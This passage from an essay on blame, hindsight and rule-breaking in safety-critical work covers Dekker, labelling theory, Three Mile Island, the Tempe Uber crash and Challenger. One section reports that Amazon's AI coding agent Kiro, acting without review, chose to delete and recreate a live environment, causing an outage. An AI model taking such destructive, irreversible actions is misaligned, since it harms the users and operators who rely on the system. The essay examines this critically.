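The experiments on hindsight and outcome bias support the claim that judges bring something of their own to a case, and their position in an organization can also affect their judgment. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), Dekker cites research by Terry von Thaden in American hospitals, which found that doctors typically considered the results of just-culture procedures fair, while nurses typically considered them unfair. He also argues that whichever account prevails can serve powerful interests.

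But nobody's later position or purpose can change what the person at the bedside knew. Thao either believed she was holding penicillin or she didn't, and the Board of Nursing could only try to find out which. Dekker's question of how anyone proves intent is a serious problem of evidence, but people intend many things that nobody can prove.

The argument has some force because states of mind are not always definite. Suppose a nurse has skipped the bar-code scan on most days for three weeks. This morning she skips it again, without deciding to or exactly forgetting. There may be no true answer to whether she "knowingly" broke the rule, in which case a reviewer who ticks yes or no is creating the answer. Such cases are probably common in habitual work, but they differ from one in which a nurse reads the warning on the screen and overrides it.

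Dekker goes further in one passage, where he objects to treating the past as a finished object and calls it "a dimension of our present experience". This is fair if applied to accident reports, because their writers choose what to include, but it would undermine his own complaints if applied to the accidents themselves. In the PSNet interview, he discusses Kimberly Hiatt, a Seattle nurse who gave a child an overdose, lost her job and killed herself seven months later. He says it later became very difficult to connect her actions to the child's death. That matters only if there is a truth about what caused the death, regardless of what her employer found convenient to believe.

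### Labels in Becker and Christie

Dekker took much of this from the sociology of crime. The American sociologist Howard Becker argued in *Outsiders* (1963) that social groups create deviance by making rules and applying them to particular people, whom they label as outsiders. On this view, which became known as labelling theory, deviance is not a quality of the act. The Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie, in *A Suitable Amount of Crime* (2004), wrote that any unwanted act has dozens of possible meanings. People may see it as madness, misplaced honour, youthful bravado or crime, and courts, psychiatrists, teachers and priests can each deal with it in their own way. Dekker applies Christie's method to a hospital when he lists possible readings of the New Zealand surgeon's case.

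Becker's theory offers less support for the strong reading than the passage in Dekker's article suggests. *Outsiders* also has a category for the falsely accused, whom others treat as deviant although they broke no rule, and another for secret deviants, who broke a rule without being noticed. Neither category makes sense unless people can break or keep a rule regardless of how others label them. Becker's best-known examples were also marijuana users and dance musicians, who were plausibly outsiders only because others said so, whereas the deaths in Christchurch were losses however anyone described them.

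### What "socially constructed" can mean

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking wrote *The Social Construction of What?* (1999) because he thought that people used the phrase "social construction" for very different claims. Someone who calls a thing socially constructed usually means at least that it was not inevitable. Many add that it is bad, and some that people should get rid of it. Hacking also distinguished an idea, such as a legal category, from the things people classify with it.

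Negligent manslaughter is constructed in Hacking's minimal sense because the category could have been otherwise, as New Zealand's change in the law shows. The country once required only ordinary negligence. *Proposed resolutions to the controversial standard of gross negligence manslaughter* (2018) traces its move to the present test, a "major departure" from the expected standard of care. Parliament of New Zealand's *Crimes Amendment Act 1997* (1997) inserted the section that now contains this test, and excluded anything done before it came into force that November. If two surgeons had made the same moderate error a week apart, on either side of that date, only the earlier one would have risked a conviction, even though the change in the law did not alter what happened in either operation.

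Hacking was also interested in how people respond to being classified. Dekker gives a good example, again from New Zealand. After an airliner crashed near Palmerston North in 1995 and killed four people, prosecutors charged the pilots with manslaughter and won access to the cockpit voice recorder. Other pilots soon began disabling the recorders on their own flights. Treating the two pilots as suspects changed how their colleagues behaved, and probably made it harder to learn from the next accident. The label had a real and worrying effect on what happened afterwards, but it did not change what the crew had already done.

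In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the American philosopher John Searle addressed the remaining puzzle of how something can depend on human agreement and still be a matter of fact. A piece of paper is a banknote only because people accept a rule that paper of a certain origin counts as money. Yet a shopkeeper can be wrong about the note in her hand, and a forgery that nobody ever detects is still a forgery. People accept the general rule and do not have to agree again about each note. In the same way, a pilot who flies eleven hours under a ten-hour limit has broken the limit even if nobody checks the log.

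Negligence fits Searle's pattern less neatly than forgery does. The rule for banknotes settles nearly every case, but deciding what counts as "reasonable care" takes a good deal of judgment. A court's verdict creates a conviction that stands until another court overturns it, even if the jury got everything wrong, but it can't change whether the defendant was careless. Dekker writes that an organization's choice of language turns a practitioner into an offender. He is right about the person's official standing, but the choice of language doesn't change how carefully the person worked.

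### Dekker on both sides

Dekker comes closest to the strong reading in *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* (2007), which attacks measuring safety by counting errors. The title comes from a mock calculation. If medical errors kill 98,000 Americans a year and there are 700,000 doctors, each doctor accounts for 0.14 deaths a year. The country's 80 million gun owners cause about 1,500 accidental deaths, or 0.000019 each, so doctors come out some 7,500 times more dangerous. (The lower estimate of 44,000 medical deaths would make it about 3,350.) Dekker calls the comparison ridiculous, and it is, because doctors treat sick people all day while most guns sit in storage. But this objection concerns the choice of denominator and leaves open whether there are errors to count.

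Dekker's more serious evidence is a study by Hollnagel and Amalberti of a scheme for recording errors. Psychologists and air traffic controllers watched other controllers at work and noted errors as they happened. Although both groups had received the same instruction, they recorded different numbers and kinds of errors, and very few appeared on both lists. The controllers on duty could tell the observers that both lists were wrong, because what looked like errors were deliberate ways of managing problems, some of which the observers had not noticed. Dekker infers that a community of specialists constructs the errors it claims to find, and that there is "nothing inherently 'true' about the error at all". He concludes that whether errors exist "depends on whom you ask".

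The study shows that trained observers can be very bad at recognizing errors. But the controllers on duty could correct the observers only because the observers had got something wrong. The controllers knew what they had been trying to do, and an action taken on purpose to deal with a foreseen problem is not a slip, even if an observer records it as one. Dekker says that siding with the practitioners misses the point, but his example is persuasive largely because they seem to be right.

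Dekker also gives the example of a pilot who enters the wrong altitude in the flight computer. He shows that an observer using one auditing scheme could record this as a "procedure error" or a "proficiency error". That is a real defect in the scheme, but the altitude is wrong whichever category the observer chooses.

Dekker also compares himself to Galileo. James Reason and Alan Hobbs had declined to discuss whether errors exist, calling it a "doubtful line of argument", and Dekker likens such dismissals to the Church's defence of an Earth-centred universe. He borrows from the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend the idea that a ruling theory shapes which facts people can see. That may be true, but Galileo was right because the Earth goes round the Sun, and it did so even when nearly everyone believed otherwise. The same paper warns that organizations can become overconfident about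 their defences against failure and can misjudge hazards, which would be impossible if those hazards existed only in the way people described them.

The later article contains both readings, sometimes within a page. Dekker describes culpability as a "flux" of social and political forces, not an essence that an investigation could uncover. Yet after criticizing the definition of negligence, he says that such judgments are not impossible to make and that the need for them "is not the problem". He objects to guidance written as if an organization only had to draw a clear line. He adds that people have some discretion at work, and that no system can relieve them of their responsibility in exercising it.

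In the PSNet interview he calls it uncontroversial that some people are less fit for a job than others, and he accepts punishment as a last resort. Darby quotes a statement that a just culture accepts nobody's account as the true one, but also a warning that staying silent can make a normal mistake "look dishonest". The warning implies that the mistake was not in fact dishonest, however others judged it.

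His premises support only the weak reading. The fact that people need judgment to find something out does not settle whether there was something to find. Radiologists need judgment to read a scan, and they disagree, but their judgment does not create the tumour. The word "inhere" makes this easy to miss. Being too heavy for a bridge does not inhere in a lorry, because it also depends on the bridge, which people built, but a lorry can still be too heavy before anyone weighs it. Culpability may well depend in the same way on standards that people have made, without depending on the verdict of whoever judges the case afterwards.

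### Who draws the line

If the facts often support more than one verdict, it matters who chooses between them. Dekker points to a 2003 European directive that barred states from prosecuting people who report incidents, except in cases of gross negligence. The state's own courts decide what counts as gross negligence, so an air traffic controller considering a report has to trust the institution the directive was supposed to restrain.

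Dekker discusses several alternatives to leaving the decision with ordinary prosecutors. Some countries have a judge of instruction, who examines a prosecutor's case before it can go ahead and can weigh the interests of others in the industry. Some place the prosecutor inside the aviation regulator, where they are likely to know the work. Professions can also discipline their own members. Dekker warns that a regulator might prosecute a pilot to distract attention from its poor oversight, and that a profession might sacrifice a member to keep the courts from getting involved. In the PSNet interview, he recommends mixing levels of the hierarchy, so that a theatre nurse would help to judge a surgeon.

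These proposals are sensible and make most sense on the weak reading. Dekker favours prosecutors who know the industry because outsiders would "overlook or misjudge" subtle features of a professional's performance. He wants the nurse on the panel because she sees things in the operating theatre that a surgeon or an administrator may not.

A defender of the strong reading could say that the panel only needs to be fair, and that no independent truth about blame is necessary. Some procedures work like that. If people agree to a fair lottery, whoever wins is the right winner. The political philosopher John Rawls, whose ideas the interviewer brings up, used the criminal trial as his example of the opposite kind. The correct result of a trial is to convict the defendant only if he committed the offence, and even a scrupulously fair trial can reach the wrong one. Most people accused after an accident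 would want the panel to be right about them as well as fair.

Step 5 makes the stronger claim that who draws the line matters *more* than where it lies. The New Zealand reform is a reason to doubt this. Parliament changed the standard for manslaughter but left police, prosecutors and juries in place, and the change still determined which errors could make a doctor a criminal. Dekker answers that the location of the line will always be less predictable than a stable arrangement about who draws it, and that uncertainty about who draws it will override any guidance about where it lies. That could be true of many hospitals and airlines, but it is a claim about how staff behave, and he does not compare organizations that settled who would judge with organizations that settled what the standard would be.

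## Who assigns blame and what they stand to gain

If the facts of an accident allow more than one verdict, the interests of whoever chooses the verdict matter. An organization that built the equipment, employed the operator or licensed the plant often makes that choice, and it usually loses less if one person is blamed.

### How one person's fault can help an organization

During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators misread their instruments, concluded that too much water was flowing, and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), a study of who takes the blame when automated systems fail, traces this coverage to press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

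Blaming an accident on one person's mistake limits a company's liability. A mistake on one night shift leads to claims about that night, whereas a defective design could lead to claims about every plant that shares it. The company saves more when the person blamed is a customer or a contractor than when they are an employee, because American employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence.

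Blaming the operators also protects the design. No instrument at Three Mile Island showed the operators the level of cooling water directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Carmakers once benefited in the same way. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recall in *Unsafe at any AUC* that until Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the industry preferred to blame crashes on reckless driving, which left the cars out of the discussion.

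An organization that has found a culprit can avoid expensive changes. When the accident began, workers were trying to unclog a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Retraining a shift of operators costs much less than a shutdown. Blaming a few individuals also reassures the public somewhat, since people can then believe that other reactors are safe. Dekker (2002) describes this as assuming that a system will be safer once the "bad apples" are gone.

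None of this shows that anybody blamed the operators *in order to* secure these benefits. Dekker thinks that even investigators who accept the new view easily slip back into the old one, partly because inquiries emphasize the causes closest to the accident. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island had no reactor to protect, and one of its main recommendations was to design control rooms around the people who use them. Yet the commission also reported that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The plant's managers had every reason to point out that the operators made things worse, but it was also true, as Elish accepts.

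### One falling tool, three reports

The organization that writes an accident report can influence what readers conclude without saying anything false. Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018), in *Accident Report Interpretation*, tested this with a real accident on a construction site. A fitter had knocked a torque multiplier, a tool for tightening large bolts, off a scaffold. It fell eight floors and could easily have killed someone, but nobody was injured.

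The researchers randomly assigned 93 staff at three construction companies to read one of three reports, with 31 readers for each, and asked every reader for three corrective actions. The first was the company's own report with the names changed. It described events in sequence and concentrated on what the fitters had done wrong. Heraghty wrote the other two. One listed strengths and weaknesses in the briefing, the staff, the tools, the surroundings and the task. The other gave each person's account in their own words, including where they disagreed, followed by the constraints they had worked under.

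| Recommendations | Company's report | System analysis | Several accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish someone | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Train or remind the people involved | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Say what people should have done | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| All aimed at people | 27 (28%) | 8 (8%) | 5 (5%) |

One reader of the company's report wanted "immediate dismissal of mechanical crew". A reader of the several accounts suggested that managers reconsider their spending limits where safety was involved. The overall difference between the reports was far larger than chance would easily produce. Still, most recommendations concerned the system even among readers of the company's report, and more than half of the 27 aimed at people were remarks such as "workers should have used the tool lanyards", which criticize the fitters without proposing to do anything to them. The four proposed punishments could have come from as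 few as two readers.

A bigger problem with the design is that the two new reports contained facts that the company's report left out, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of style from that of information. Heraghty and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that style partly determines which facts a writer thinks worth including. That seems right, and the company's report gives a small example. It mentioned only in passing, in a paragraph about people fetching tools, that the fitters had asked for a larger wrench, which would have made the multiplier unnecessary, and that "commercial reasons" had ruled it out.

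Heraghty also worked for one of the companies, and the analysis relied on how he classified the answers, although a second person's independent classification closely matched his. Dekker and his co-authors had an interest in the result too, since it supports what Dekker had argued for years. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the experiment with the same facts in all three reports, though not to think the counts are wrong.

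### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe crash

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, the human operator takes the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and the people behind it. She allows that this can happen by accident or by design.

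Certification can shift blame onto pilots without anyone planning it. When Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, much of the trouble lay in how the pilots and the automation worked together. Elish points out that no certificate covers that interaction. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way covered by its certification, so only the pilots were left to blame.

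Elish opens her paper with a death in Tempe, Arizona. On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to prevent false alarms. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

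The Board nevertheless gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to deal with the complacency that automation produces, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

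Only one person on that list faced criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had once worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so it passed the case to another county. In March 2019 that county's attorney found no basis for charging the company. The case went back to the first office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

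Kroll and colleagues call Vasquez a moral crumple zone and argue that people make poor backups for automation, since someone with nothing to do soon stops paying attention. That is a good objection to Uber's arrangement, but the term only partly fits the case. Elish defines it by the operator's limited control, and the Board's findings indicate that Vasquez had enough control to prevent the death. The case does show that punishment can be uneven, since the investigators criticized an operator, a company and a state, but only the operator got a criminal record.

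A prosecutor can match a distracted driver to a familiar offence much more easily than a company's safety culture, which many people shape over several years. This legal difficulty would produce the same imbalance in blame between the driver and Uber even if no prosecutor cared about Uber's fortunes.

### Amazon and "user error"

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business. GeekWire says the newspaper based its account of a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 on four unnamed people. They said engineers had let Kiro, a tool that can act without supervision, change a system, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the tools had the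 same permissions as a human operator, and nobody had to review their changes.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said someone had given a role the wrong permissions, which could happen with any tool or none. The company added that the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

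The two accounts of the December deletion could both be true, although the phrase "user error, not AI" presents them as rivals. The excessive permissions explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, while the newspaper's sources were describing why it did so. An engineer with the same permissions might have chosen a less destructive repair. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review before anyone changes a live system, which is the kind of remedy the new view recommends. The company would have had little reason to introduce it if it really thought one careless user was the whole problem.

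A second dispute followed in March, after four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping website in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Someone deleted the phrase before the meeting the document was written for. In its second public statement, Amazon said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems had then "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have".

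Amazon sells tools like Kiro to its cloud customers, so it has an interest in keeping the word "AI" out of these explanations. It still has that interest in 2026. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026), a post by an Amazon engineer, advertises a product for which thousands of autonomous agents wrote all the code. Employees with a grievance might well prefer to blame the tools, since Amazon had announced some 30,000 job cuts since October while urging its engineers to use AI. The dispute has not changed since March. Amazon stands by "user error", and the newspaper's main sources on the December outage remain anonymous.

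### OpenAI and "misuse"

The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. TechSpot quotes their claim that the company distributed "a defective product" which gave detailed instructions for suicide to a minor, and that it put profits ahead of children's safety.

OpenAI filed its answer in November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's position that Raine's death was a tragedy but that ChatGPT did not cause it. According to the company, the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and he had told it that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. TechSpot quotes the filing as attributing the harm "in whole or in part" to Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". In Claims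 Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that the company was trying "to find fault in everyone else" and that Raine had used ChatGPT in just the way it was programmed to act.

The list of five kinds of use reads like an accusation against a dead boy, but it is also a legal precaution. A defendant may lose a defence it leaves out of its answer to the complaint, so lawyers tend to include every defence they can. "Unforeseeable" probably appears because American manufacturers are generally liable for misuse they should have foreseen.

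OpenAI's best evidence also makes it harder to argue that Raine's use of ChatGPT was unforeseeable. If ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times, the company can fairly say that its safeguards responded. But that would also mean that the software detected signs of danger more than 100 times while the conversations continued, and that OpenAI had prepared a response for this kind of use. The argument about his earlier suicidal thoughts does not have this weakness, because it concerns what caused his death and could be correct even if the product was badly designed.

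After the family sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents whose teenager may be in distress. These changes make it harder to argue that nothing could have been done differently, but like Amazon's peer review, they are not an admission of fault. American courts generally refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, because doing so would give companies a reason to leave hazards unfixed. At the end of November 2025, the case was still at an early stage in a San Francisco court, which had not ruled on whether either account was true.

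### Blaming the computer

People can also escape blame by shifting it to a computer, as the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in her 1996 article *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. A bank clerk who tells a customer that "the computer made a mistake" is often right in a sense, because the computer did play a part. Computers also seem natural candidates for blame because they have taken over tasks from people who used to be accountable for them. But nobody can sue a computer or ask it for an explanation, and once the customer accepts the excuse, people tend to stop looking for whoever wrote or installed the program.

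Nissenbaum listed blaming the computer as one of four barriers to accountability. Another was the problem of "many hands", which arises because when dozens of people contribute to a program, each can truthfully say that they did not cause the harm alone. The third was the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, and the fourth was that software companies claim the rights of ownership while disclaiming liability. Kroll and colleagues find the problem of many hands in AI development today, where complexity obscures who was responsible. They also find the belief that failure is inevitable, with companies habitually treating failures as unpredictable.

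Saying "the system failed" can serve the same purpose, which should worry supporters of the new view. Kroll and colleagues write that responsibility for accidents lies with the system as a whole, and a manager who cut a safety budget could readily agree. In the Tempe case, "inadequate safety culture" sounds as if nobody in particular was involved, but somebody decided to remove the second operator. In the Amazon case, the engineers who let Kiro act unsupervised would have benefited if everyone had accepted that the tool made the decision. AI laboratories face a similar temptation when they explain break-ins by their own agents.

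The more technical or systemic explanation isn't necessarily the disinterested one. Front-line workers benefit from it, and so do executives if it is vague enough.

### How much an interest proves

When a company would blame the user whatever had happened, its doing so is very weak evidence. Suppose that an outage is equally likely to come from a user's error or from a faulty tool. The tool's maker blames the user in 95 per cent of cases where the user was at fault, and in 80 per cent of cases where the tool was. (These figures are invented.) If the maker blames the user, then:

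P(user at fault | maker blames user) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

The maker's statement raises the probability that the tool was not at fault from 50 to 54 per cent. This is very weak evidence, but a reader would still be wrong to take it as a sign that the tool was to blame. An admission is much stronger evidence. If the maker admits a fault in the tool in the remaining cases, the probability that the tool was at fault rises to 80 per cent, because a maker seldom admits a fault that isn't there.

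That makes a note by Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the infrastructure behind Amazon's website, more informative than either of the company's public statements. Roytburg reports that Treadwell acknowledged in the note that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established. He had no obvious reason to write that if it was false. The deleted phrase about AI-assisted changes is harder to interpret, because it could have been removed for being wrong or for being true and embarrassing.

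A stake in the outcome can bias investigators' choice of questions more than their answers. The finding that Vasquez was looking at her phone would still be true if Uber had paid for the investigation. But Uber's own investigators might have stopped there and never asked who had decided to send her out alone.

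## Rule-breaking that keeps the work going

Investigators can find a broken rule behind many accidents, because people in hazardous work often break rules, mostly without harm. *Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 2016), a paper on offshore oil and gas work, points out that people may call a departure from procedure a violation when it goes wrong and initiative when it succeeds. Dekker says something similar about error. But a violation is easier to identify than many errors, since a worker who knowingly ignores a rule has done so before anyone sees the result. It is often harder to tell why the worker ignored the rule, and whether it was for the sake of the job.

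### Four kinds of violation

James Reason first became interested in violations because of the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. He and later writers distinguish four main kinds by their causes.

| Kind | What leads to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | A shortcut has become the group's normal way of working, and people may take it without thinking | Nurses on Julie Thao's unit scanned only about half of the medications they gave |
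| Optimizing | The worker wants excitement, relief from boredom or a chance to impress | A ship's officer passes close to another vessel to show off his handling |
| Situational | Time, staffing, equipment or the workplace makes the rule hard or impossible to follow | A railway worker stands between moving wagons because the coupling is too short to join them otherwise |
| Exceptional | Something rare happens, often an emergency | A pipeline inspector jumps into a pit to save a colleague overcome by fumes |

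Hudson and colleagues add a category, the unintentional violation, for people who don't know the rule or could not obey it, but they concede that this is not strictly a violation.

Reason (2008), in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, traces routine and optimizing violations to personal goals (least effort and thrills) and situational violations to defects in the workplace. A situational violation can become routine, since a worker who first breaks a rule because the job requires it may find the forbidden way easier and keep using it when there is no need. Reason also says that optimizing violations are more a reminder that people pursue several goals at once than a separate type. An investigator who has found one motive for a violation may therefore have missed another.

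### Why following every rule can stop the work

Safety researchers call a job as rules and managers describe it "work as imagined", and the job as people carry it out "work as done". Railway shunting, the joining and separating of wagons, shows how the two can differ. When an engine pushed one set of wagons up to another, British Rail's rule book required shunters to wait until the wagons stopped before getting between them to fasten the coupling. But some couplings were too short to reach unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only for a moment as the wagons met. Shunters could join these wagons only by breaking the rule. Reason writes that in British Rail's last years an unacceptable number of shunters died each year between the buffers.

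He thinks such conflicts become more likely as a technology matures. After an accident, managers tend to prohibit the actions that contributed to it, so the range of permitted actions shrinks, while the range needed to finish the job on time may stay the same.

British Rail supported research on the problem, including Free's 1994 thesis on shunters, *The Role of Procedural Violations in Railway Accidents*. In a 1998 study, the psychologist Rebecca Lawton identified violations in freight yards, such as staying between vehicles while asking the driver to move them, and grouped them by possible reasons, such as time pressure and heavy workload. She found that the organization, the situation, group norms and individual differences all contributed. *Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting*, based on observations of and interviews with 23 consultant anaesthetists, reports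 a similar mixture of influences from the rule, the person and the situation.

Reason reports a survey of 4,000 people at a petrochemical plant in north-west England. Procedure use was 80 per cent for jobs critical to safety or quality, but only 30 per cent of respondents used procedures when solving problems and 10 per cent during maintenance. Fifty-six per cent of operators and 51 per cent of managers used "black books", private notes on how to do a job that workers guard and pass on to newcomers, so managers at the plant had some knowledge of how people worked.

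Petrochemical workers gave several reasons for not following procedures. Some said the job wouldn't get done if they followed the procedure to the letter. Others did not know a procedure existed, assumed they knew what was in it, or preferred to rely on their own skill. Only the first reason clearly describes a bad rule. Workers also have a motive to mention an impossible procedure before their own impatience, so these answers are better evidence of what people consider a respectable excuse than of how often each reason applies.

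Aircraft maintenance seems to depend even more on departures from procedure. In *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, Dekker cites research by McDonald and colleagues for the claim that mechanics cannot do a third of maintenance jobs if they follow the formal procedures. Almost all mechanics use unofficial documents. Dekker regards this as skilled adaptation by professionals who get the job done despite their organization, though he accepts that it can expose the system to greater risk.

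Unions have used the gap between rules and actual work to put pressure on employers. British train crews who "worked to rule" during disputes insisted on, among other things, every break and rest period due to them, many of which they normally gave up. Trains ran late and ended the day scattered around the country, which disrupted the next timetable. The crews broke no laws and endangered nobody. The timetable worked only because staff usually gave the railway time that it had not planned for. The rules may still have been useful, since a driver who takes all his breaks is presumably more alert than one who skips them.

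### How a departure becomes normal

In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how an organization can approach an accident without anyone deciding to take a large risk. He pictured daily work as moving within a space that has three boundaries: bankruptcy, unbearable workload, and the limit of safe operation. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers avoid overload by finding easier methods, including what Hollnagel calls the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. Both tend to move the work closer to the safety boundary, and only safety rules and campaigns push it back.

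People get much better information about the first two boundaries than about the third. A manager sees the costs every month and a worker feels tired every evening, but neither may know where the limit of safety lies until somebody crosses it. Extra layers of protection can make this worse, because skipping one usually has no visible effect. Hudson and colleagues add that a violator almost always assumes everyone else will do the right thing. A maintenance crew that doesn't check a system for flammable gas may go years without an accident, until a colleague drops a hammer and makes a spark.

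In *Violations and migrations in health care* (2006), Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues developed Rasmussen's idea into a three-phase model of how a violation first occurs, stabilizes, and then either recedes or grows until it harms someone. They argue that most violations have little effect on safety and improve performance and job satisfaction, which is why managers often tolerate or even encourage them. Violations can occur only where there are rules and safeguards to bypass, so very safe industries may see more violations than errors. A manager who counts violations to measure danger could therefore judge a heavily protected workplace more dangerous than one with hardly any protection.

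The remedies depend on the phase and include relaxing some constraints, strengthening control by colleagues and restraining dangerous individuals. *When good workers ignore the rules*, a report on deliberate non-compliance published in Alberta, likewise finds that rule-breaking becomes more normal when colleagues don't correct one another. The migration model is plausible, but it allows a departure from the rules to stabilize, recede or grow. Almost any history will therefore fit it afterwards, and it gives a ward manager little help in predicting which shortcuts will grow.

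In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how people come to accept a danger. The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joint, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they analysed it, concluded that enough margin remained, and allowed flights to continue. Later damage seemed less alarming because they compared it with damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on the idea in high-risk industries and likewise emphasized that acceptance is gradual.

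Repeated success was much weaker evidence of safety than it must have felt at the time. The shuttle had flown 24 times before that launch without losing a crew. If the true risk of losing one had been 1 in 25 on every flight, and the flights were independent, the chance of such a record would have been:

P(no loss in 24 flights) = (24/25)^24 ≈ 0.38

A very dangerous shuttle would still have had a better than one in three chance of a clean record. A nurse who skips a scan learns even less from each uneventful shift, because most unscanned bags contain the right drug anyway.

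Vaughan expected to find that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule. She concluded instead that they had largely followed NASA's procedures, which allowed them to accept known risks formally. Writers who cite Challenger as an example of habitual rule-breaking overlook this finding. The engineers departed from their original expectations about the joint through the official process, so stricter obedience to the rules would not have corrected the problem.

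### Back to being a violation

After an accident, investigators tend to compare what people did with the written procedure, while those people's colleagues had compared it with ordinary practice. Dekker writes that conduct the organization had accepted as normal then looks highly deviant or even negligent to outsiders. He wants investigators to ask why it had been normal, a question that can help prevent the next accident.

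The nurses on Thao's unit who skipped the bar-code scan also skipped it on days when nothing went wrong. Managers who knew and did nothing have little reason to be shocked, and a worker can reasonably complain if they enforce a rule only against the person whose patient dies. But the patient's family could answer that the whole ward should have been scanning.

Investigators sometimes call an action a violation when it broke no rule. Hudson and colleagues, citing an early paper by Reason, count five of the seven human actions that led directly to the Chernobyl explosion as deliberate departures from written rules. In a later chapter, Reason emphasizes that the operators' task made violations inevitable and that the test plan included some of them. In 1992 advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency corrected their earlier statement that the rules had forbidden running the reactor at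 such low power. They found that there should have been a ban, but there was none at the time. The case supports Dekker's warning about labels applied in hindsight.

### Two models of procedures

In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003), Dekker contrasts two models of how procedures make work safe. In the first model, a procedure is the safest known way to do a task, and safety comes from following it. An organization that wants fewer accidents should therefore make sure that people know the procedures and follow them. In the second, a procedure is a resource that cannot anticipate every situation, and safety comes from skill in judging when and how to adapt it. The organization should therefore find out why practice differs from procedure and help people develop that skill.

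Dekker prefers the second model, but he points out that it leaves workers exposed to blame. People can fault them for being inflexible if they follow a rule that doesn't fit the situation, or for departing from the rule if they adapt and it goes badly.

The Piper Alpha disaster shows what can happen when people follow a rule that doesn't fit the situation. After an explosion on this North Sea oil and gas platform in July 1988, emergency procedures required the crew to gather near the galley, high up in the accommodation. The galley was directly in the path of a later fireball, and most of those who complied died. The survivors included divers who ignored the instruction, went down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat. By contrast, the inspector who jumps into the pit after his colleague breaks a rule that does fit. He has been trained to radio for help and stay out, and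 the fumes overcome him too.

The people who died in both examples acted much as others might have, but they were not equally able to tell whether the rule fitted. The crew of Piper Alpha had little way of knowing that the place they had trained to go to would burn. The inspector had been trained for exactly this danger but gave way to an impulse to help. Dekker's bind is real for workers who can't tell whether a rule fits, but it is a much weaker defence for those who can.

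Reason makes a similar point in a classification of twelve kinds of rule-related behaviour. He first asks whether the rule was good, bad or missing, so breaking a rule can be correct and obeying one can be a mistake. Whether an action was correct then depends on how accurately the person perceived the hazard, which an investigator can in principle assess without knowing the outcome. But where no rule exists, Reason classes an improvisation as correct or mistaken according to whether its outcome was acceptable. This builds outcome bias into the definition, because a reckless improvisation that happened to succeed would count as correct.

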